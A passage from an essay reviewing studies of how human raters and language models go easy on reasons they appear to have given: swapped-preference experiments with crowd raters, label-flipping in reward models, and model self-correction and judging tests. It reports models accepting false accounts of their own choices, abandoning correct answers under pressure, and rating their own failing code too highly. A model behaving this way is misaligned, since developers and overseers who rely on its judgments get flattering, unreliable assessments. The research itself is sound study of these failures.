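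Suggestions that appeared while people were writing had more influence than similar suggestions that another group read as ordinary text. This matters for selective laziness because a reader of ordinary text is evaluating someone else's words, while a writer who accepts a suggestion is producing an argument. The argumentative theory predicts that writers will be easily satisfied with reasons for what they are saying. The result also fits studies of false feedback, in which people who explained an opinion they had never held sometimes came to hold it.

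Other explanations are possible. Writers may have paid more attention to the suggestions than readers did, or seen them while still making up their minds. A direct test would be to have the writers judge the assistant's arguments afterwards, with the assistant's words marked in some cases and not in others.

Warning people about the bias made no difference, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. Yet a single sentence about who had written the news comments did change how readers treated fallacies in them. Those readers were looking for errors in a finished text, whereas the writers were trying to finish their own. If raters who have to justify their choices in writing let a writing assistant complete the justification, a reminder that the assistant may be biased probably won't be enough to make them check what it wrote.

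## Raters who did not notice that their preference had been swapped

Some developers ask raters to write a short reason for each choice, partly to check that they chose with care. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters writing these reasons notice when the page shows the answer they rejected as the one they chose. Nine times out of ten, they wrote a reason without objecting.

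### Four pages with the wrong answer

Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. For each pair, they read the conversation so far, compared the two answers side by side and picked the better one. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked why. Four of those ten pages showed the answer they had not picked.

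Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven people made all 18 objections, and the other 39 did not object to any of their four swaps.

The swaps were hard to catch. The page didn't show which side the answer had been on, and the other answer was out of sight. The answers were at most 500 characters long, and some pairs may have been very similar, since Wu excluded only those that differed by less than about a tenth of their characters. Many participants probably had only a weak preference to begin with. They agreed with the choice recorded in the dataset 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

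Wu's count was also strict because it included only explicit statements, such as "This is not the answer I selected". A participant who criticized the answer on the page without saying they had not chosen it was counted as not having noticed.

### Where the reasons came from

Wu had language models sort the 200 explanations by the answer their content matched, and then checked the sorting by hand.

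| What the explanation drew on | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped answer | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped answer had a list |
| The original answer | 69 (34.5%) | A remark about the detail on Columbus's aims, which only the original answer gave |
| Neither (generic) | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |
| Nothing: the participant objected | 18 (9%) | "I believe you might have the responses mixed up" |

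One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the one that said Venus shines like a bright star in the morning, and that people may have carried its association with the Devil over to Lucifer. The rejected answer said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. When the page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice, the participant called it "specific and accurate" and pointed to the comparison with the moon and the sun. Only the rejected answer made that comparison, so the participant must have found the reason on the page. It is also a poor reason, because a planet's brightness doesn't explain how the Devil got its name.

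The 42 explanations like this one are the only clear cases of people defending an answer they had rejected. Wu treats the 69 explanations that match the original answer as a sign of implicit memory, but they could equally come from people in a hurry, who typed the reason they already had in mind without reading the page again. So participants adopted the swapped answer in at least 21% of cases, and in at most 56.5% if all the generic explanations, which would suit any answer, are included. Both figures are well below the 91% of swaps that participants did not object to.

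### Why 9% here and about half in 2015

In the 2015 study by Trouche and colleagues, 53% and 46% of people said they had noticed the swap once they knew about the trick. Wu's 9% is the share of swaps that people objected to unprompted. The table also includes the face experiment by Taya and colleagues, in which people also typed their reasons and the detection rate depended heavily on how it was measured.

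| What the researchers counted | 2015 experiments | Taya and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people objected to at once | Not reported | 17% | 9% |
| People who objected at least once | Not reported | 37.5% | 22% |
| People who showed awareness during or after the task | Not reported | 75% | 40% |
| People who said they had noticed, once told of the trick | 53% and 46% | 81% | Not reported |

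Wu's 40% includes nine people who never objected but described the swap in a final questionnaire. It is the fairest figure to compare with the 2015 figures, and the gap between them is small. The 2015 figures are also generous, since only about 17% of all participants in the first experiment and 18% in the second both said they had noticed and identified the right problem.

The tasks also differed. Wu's raters had only picked between two model-written texts, so they had no wording of their own to recognize.

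Some of Wu's silent raters probably noticed. Grassi and colleagues asked people who had objected to some swaps why they had kept quiet about others, and most said they assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that something had gone wrong with the experiment. A paid rater clicking through a web page could easily assume the same. Wu argues that this makes no difference to developers, who record only the choice. But it matters for selective laziness, because a rater who suspects an error and writes a reason anyway is doing so out of politeness rather than a failure to think critically.

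### A reason written after the choice

Raters who are asked to explain a choice they have already made no longer have to judge whether the answer is good. They only have to find something in its favour, and most answers have something. In the 2015 study, writing a reason rarely made people drop a wrong answer. Wu's results are more extreme, since some raters gave reasons for an answer they had rejected seconds earlier.

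A written reason is therefore weak evidence that the choice was right, but it can reveal that a rater clicked the wrong button. A misclick is the closest thing in ordinary rating to Wu's swap, because the rater then has to justify an answer they didn't mean to choose. If raters react as Wu's did, they will object 9% of the time, and another 34.5% of their reasons will match the answer they meant to choose. A reviewer who compared each reason with both answers could catch up to 44% of misclicks. The reviewer would learn much less about a rater who misjudged the answers, because that rater's reason would match the recorded choice.

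Developers can make mistaken clicks easier to spot by asking raters to compare the two answers. Raters for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset could see both answers, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 83% of their statements of preference mentioned both. If a rater writes that the first answer is better but clicks on the second, the statement contradicts the click. Wu's page showed only one answer, which encouraged participants to defend that answer instead of comparing it with the other.

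For NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to explain each choice in one or two sentences, and also had three to five people rate every pair independently. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and threw out pairs on which even those three were far apart. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But when raters share a belief that makes a bad argument look good, their errors aren't independent, and adding raters helps much less.

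The best evidence for written reasons comes from a classroom study, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: an invented theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, a wrong inference from the results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to do the same and write a reason for every decision.

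| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Decision with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

(The values of d′ and c are calculated from the percentages.) The students who gave reasons became much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones and only slightly stricter.

Yet many of the reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote things like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and one welcomed the fictitious references, writing "extra evidence always nice". The requirement may have helped mainly by slowing people down. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent on decisions was 297 seconds for those who wrote reasons and 121 seconds for those who didn't. The experiment can't separate the effect of writing from the effect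 of taking more time.

Unlike Wu's raters, the students were judging changes to their own work, which gave them something to defend. They also had to give a reason for each decision while they were making it, whether they accepted or rejected the suggestion. This suggests that rating pages should ask for the reason before the choice is final, and should ask what is wrong with each answer as well as what is good about it. Nobody has directly tested whether asking for the reason earlier makes a difference for raters of AI answers.

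Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose checking raters' consistency instead of their reasons. Developers would show some pairs twice, reword some questions, change the order of the answers, and give less weight to raters whose choices changed. In existing data on how harmful people found various prompts, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This method catches people who answer at random, but it would miss selective laziness, because a rater who accepts weak reasons whenever they agree with the conclusion may do so every time.

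### How wrong labels weaken a reward model

Wu swapped the preference after the rater had chosen, so the swap didn't put any wrong choices into the data. To find out what wrong choices would do, Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, flipped some of the labels that record which answer the rater preferred, and trained reward models on the result. The flips represent human error in general, and the first experiment doesn't estimate how common such errors are.

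Wu's reward models, like most others, turn scores into probabilities with the formula given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A, with score a, to answer B, with score b, the formula can be rewritten as

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a − b

The left side is the log-odds of preferring A, so the gap between two scores is just the rater's preference on another scale.

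Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer A. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so a perfectly trained model would score A 1.39 above B. If 16% of all labels are flipped at random, A loses 16% of its own votes and gains 16% of B's, so its share of the recorded choices becomes 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.704. The log-odds fall to ln(0.704/0.296) = 0.87. The model still scores A above B, but the gap is more than a third smaller.

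| True preference for A | Score gap | Recorded preference with 16% flipped | Score gap | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.27 | 32% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 70% | 0.87 | 38% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 81% | 1.42 | 52% |

Random flips weaken clear preferences the most, but they don't reverse any preference until half the labels are wrong. Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new pairs on which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a model can lose much of its signal and still pass the test.

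Wu's results follow this pattern. The smaller reward model, with 86 million parameters, lost half its average score gap when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and the larger one, with 2 billion parameters, lost half at 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The 16% is about what the arithmetic predicts, so it doesn't show that reward models are unusually fragile. The 33% is harder to explain, because a model that matched the recorded choices exactly would lose at least half of every gap once 25% of labels were flipped. The larger model therefore can't have been matching them exactly. Wu also read both figures off a curve fitted to just five flip rates.

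With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its preference on about 11% of the test pairs, though its accuracy fell by less than one point. It must have gone from right to wrong on about 6% of the pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%. Some of these reversals would happen in any retraining, but they mean that two models with nearly equal accuracy can reward different answers.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, had already flipped labels in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF. They concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong, while the models' predicted probabilities drift towards 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reported that models trained with 25% random labels remained competitive on two standard benchmarks. Both results agree with Wu's on accuracy, but one model with 7 billion parameters that Shen and colleagues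 tested did worse than their conclusion suggests. With 30% of labels flipped in HH-RLHF, it kept 79% of its best accuracy. If its best was around 68%, that leaves 54%, barely better than chance.

Wu suggests that the larger reward models developers use might tolerate more errors. The figures from Shen and colleagues don't support this, since a model with 350 million parameters kept 89% of its best accuracy on the same data.

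Wu also checked whether weaker reward models lead to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels graded the selected answers. With half the labels flipped, the selected answers were no better than random ones, but the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The grading favours the reward model trained on unflipped labels because that model graded its own selections.

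### When the errors fall on close calls

People make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal, so Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in two selective ways. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, but flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% it reversed when Wu flipped half of all labels at random.

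This test is harsher than real rating. Wu reversed every label in the group of close calls, but a rater who can't tell two answers apart and guesses will be wrong only half the time. Guessing weakens the signal from close calls, while reversing all of them trains the model toward the opposite of what raters prefer.

An earlier paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), also points the other way. It found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that flipping the labels it identified as incorrect made the model better. If many labels on close calls are already wrong, flipping them should help. The two studies may have sorted pairs differently, and neither shows how much harm ordinary mistakes on close calls do.

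A small test with real raters gives a better idea of how people err. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time: 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

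We can turn these figures into error rates by assuming that a rater has a fixed preference and records the wrong answer with probability e each time. Two sessions then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68% agreement means that e is 20%. For strong preferences e is about 15%, and for slight ones about 29%. With only ten people the estimates are rough, and some of them may have changed their minds instead of making a mistake. Still, 20% is more than the 16.3% that halved the score gap of Wu's smaller model.

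The researchers dealt with this by training only on pairs where people had called one answer much better, which left 291 of 821 judgments. That removes the least reliable labels, but it may also remove many pairs in which a sound argument and a polished bad one seemed about equally good. A reward model can learn to tell such arguments apart only from raters who examined the reasons.

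## Language models judging their own answers and those of others

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do, and they too may go easy on their own reasons. Researchers can test this more cleanly with models than with people because they can write both the user's and the model's turns in a conversation. The same flawed argument can therefore appear, word for word, as the user's or as the model's own. A model also has no memory of earlier conversations when it starts a new one, so researchers don't have to exclude half the sample for recognizing its own wording.

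### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with 2,047 wrong answers, to questions ranging from one-step sums to multi-step maths problems. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already contains the answer 3. The model can carry on writing from there. In the other version, the user asks the question and adds the same wrong answer, and the model has to reply. Tsui counted how often the model ended up with the right answer in each version and compared the two:

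blind spot = 1 − (share put right in the model's own turn) / (share put right in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 1 means it corrects the user's errors but never its own. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of the errors in its own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.572.

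The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. Few companies let outsiders write into the model's turn, so Tsui could test only two closed models. Averaged over the three sets of questions, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the open models' average success on each set. Its last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

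| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, with an inserted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, with mistakes models had really made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Part of the gap may arise because a model has to reply to a user's message but can stop after writing "3" itself, which has little to do with leniency. Similarly, in the second 2015 experiment, people who did nothing in the writing phase kept their own answer. Tsui's design can't separate who wrote the error from where it appears in the conversation, so Tsui describes the effect as one of conversational role, not authorship.

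### Why one word helps so much

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models must therefore already have been able to fix most of these errors. However, every answer in the test was wrong, so the figures can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

Tsui attributes the problem to training data. Developers train a model on example answers, which usually contain no mistakes to correct. In the ordinary collections Tsui checked, the median example had no words like "Wait" or "However" that signal a change of course. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median was 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

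To test the explanation, Tsui trained an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model corrected more of its own maths errors even though over 98% of the examples came from other subjects, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new maths. This is better evidence about a cause than anything in the research on people, because Tsui changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. But it comes from one small model, and the new examples differed from ordinary ones in more ways than their use of "Wait".

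### Mistakes the models really made

The 64.5% comes from inserted errors, most of which a model could correct when a user made them. A model's real mistakes are often about things it doesn't know, and it would still lack that knowledge if a user made the same mistake. So the figure doesn't mean that models miss two thirds of the mistakes they could fix in ordinary use.

The formula is also uninformative for real mistakes. If a model left an error in its answer, its success at correcting that error is zero by definition, so the blind spot comes out at 100% whenever the model can fix any such errors when they are presented as a user's. Tsui therefore took errors that three small models had made and not corrected, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Tsui treats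 this as a lower bound on the share of errors they knew enough to catch. Some of the corrections could also be luck, since a second attempt at a hard question sometimes succeeds.

### Rating code the model has just written

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) can show whether models become worse at telling good work from bad when the work is their own. Tsui's tests can't, because they contain only errors. GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems, and the projects' own tests established which fixes worked and which didn't. The model then rated how likely each fix was to be correct.

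The researchers measured discrimination with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column converts the AUROC to a rough d′, assuming that the ratings of working and failing fixes follow bell curves of equal width.

| When GPT-5 rated its own fix | AUROC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the fix in the user's message | 0.99 | 3.3 |
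| In the turn after writing it | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| In the same answer that contained it | 0.89 | 1.7 |

Most of the loss came from higher ratings for failing fixes. Selective laziness predicts this pattern, which appears here in discrimination, where there is the least evidence from people. The model was still good at judging its own code, but less so.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own work. So where the text appeared in the conversation wasn't enough to distort the ratings here, although it made a large difference in Tsui's tests. This is most likely because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, which prompted the model to reexamine the text. Telling a model who had written the code also had little effect. Developers can avoid most of the problem by pasting a model's work into a new conversation before asking the model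 to check it.

### An argument labeled as the model's own

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran the closest parallel to the 2015 experiments in *Who Flips?* They told each of seven models to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice exam question, then asked the same model the question in a new conversation. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, either with no source or with a note that the model had written it in an earlier session.

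GPT-5.1 gave up its right answer 23.4% of the time when the argument had no stated source and 30.4% of the time when a note said the argument was its own. All seven models gave up right answers more often with the note, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.5 points, for a model that gave up almost every answer either way, to 18.7 points, for a small model from the Qwen family.

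Responding to the label isn't necessarily a bias, because a model that learns it once argued for another answer to the same question has some reason to doubt its present one. The researchers didn't say in the note that they had instructed the model to argue for that answer. Since every argument supported a wrong answer, the experiment can't show whether a model that rejects an argument is telling good arguments from bad ones or is just strict.

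### Judges that give way

Wu's human raters rarely objected when a page showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. Wu also ran a similar test on fifteen models. Each model picked the better answer in each of 200 pairs and explained why. Wu then congratulated it on having preferred the other answer and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine of the models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 rejected one answer as "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had chosen that answer, it praised the answer as focused and clear, and criticized the one it had actually chosen for going off on a tangent.

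The models had an advantage over Wu's human raters because their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only their choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, while six still caught nearly every case. Wu concludes that some models detect the switch by matching text instead of monitoring their own judgments. But the original choice was still in the conversation, and the models that failed didn't use it. They were rather like the people in the face-rating study who missed a changed rating but could still give the original when asked.

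Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, without misstating the model's choice. The median model switched 91.4% of the time, not counting two of the fifteen models, which got a faulty version of the message. The pairs had no objectively right answer, so not every switch was a mistake, but a judge with a considered view shouldn't abandon it nine times out of ten because someone disagrees.

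*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found the same tendency with arguments. Models accepted an argument more often when a user raised it against their answer than when they judged both answers side by side. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the tendency among copies of one model that could see each other's answers. When two copies disagreed, the researchers recorded how often a copy adopted the other's answer and how often it kept its own. On exam questions, the rate of adopting the other's answer was 61 percentage points higher for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, so the model can have kept its own answer in no more than a fifth of disagreements. When the researchers removed the labels showing whose answer was whose, the gap fell to about 2 points, which is roughly what one would expect, since neither copy is a better reasoner than the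 other. One smaller model tended to keep its own answers on school maths, but this pattern was less common.

This looks like the reverse of what Nikeghbal and colleagues found, because their models gave extra weight to their own arguments, while these gave it to someone else's. In both cases, however, the label favoured the challenge over the answer the model had just given. The problem may be less that models favour themselves than that they cannot hold a position once something in the conversation contradicts it. Disagreement is supposed to make people scrutinise arguments carefully, but it seems to make many of these models agree with the challenge.

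### Models that argue with one another

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) asked whether debating models behave as the argumentative theory describes. Four models of very different sizes answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, criticized each other's answers and revised their own over four rounds. Their scores rose and drew closer together. The scores hardly changed when each model revised alone, and the weaker models got worse when the criticism was irrelevant to the question.

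Pecher checked ten of the questions by hand to look for the difference between lazy speakers and careful listeners. After the first round of criticism, the models gave 14 more right answers out of 160 than when revising alone (about 9 percentage points). Pecher calls the effect relatively weak, and the largest model did worse in the debate than alone.

I don't read this as evidence of the asymmetry itself. The critics were told to find faults, and that alone could explain their vigilance. They also had knowledge that the others lacked. Pecher found that about 90% of valid criticisms preceded a right answer, compared with 53% of invalid ones, but easy questions would produce both valid criticisms and right answers even if the criticisms had no effect. In some debates, a model that had been right switched to the majority's wrong answer.

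The clearest result is that groups of four identical models gained nothing from debating at any of the three model sizes tested, and the groups of small and medium models did slightly worse. Pecher takes this as support for the theory, in which debate helps only when people disagree. Tsui's figures for real mistakes suggest a simpler reason, that copies of a model catch few of its errors. If a model gets 40% of its answers wrong and a copy can catch 4% to 11% of those errors, criticism from copies adds at most 2 to 4 percentage points. That is one or two questions in Pecher's sets of 50, and bad criticism could easily cancel it out.

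### How far the likeness to people goes

Both people and models leave errors in their own work that they would catch in someone else's, but researchers propose quite different causes. Mercier and Sperber think people offer weak reasons because a listener will object if necessary, while Tsui attributes the models' blind spot to training data with few examples of anyone changing course partway through an answer. Tsui does suggest a link between the two: the examples come from people who prefer polished answers. But that preference concerns finished texts. Nobody has shown that it passes people's laxity about their own reasons on to models, and a blind spot in models is not evidence for the theory about people.

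*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a moral version of the double standard, in which models used statistics about professions to guess whether someone was a man, then called a person who did the same incompetent and immoral. This concerns how models judge a person, and doesn't show that they read other people's arguments more closely than their own.

Developers already use newer models than these studies tested, and the results may not carry over to them. The reasoning models Tsui tested had almost no blind spot, which suggests that the problem shrinks as more models reason before they answer. But GPT-5 also reasons, and it still rated its own failing code too highly.
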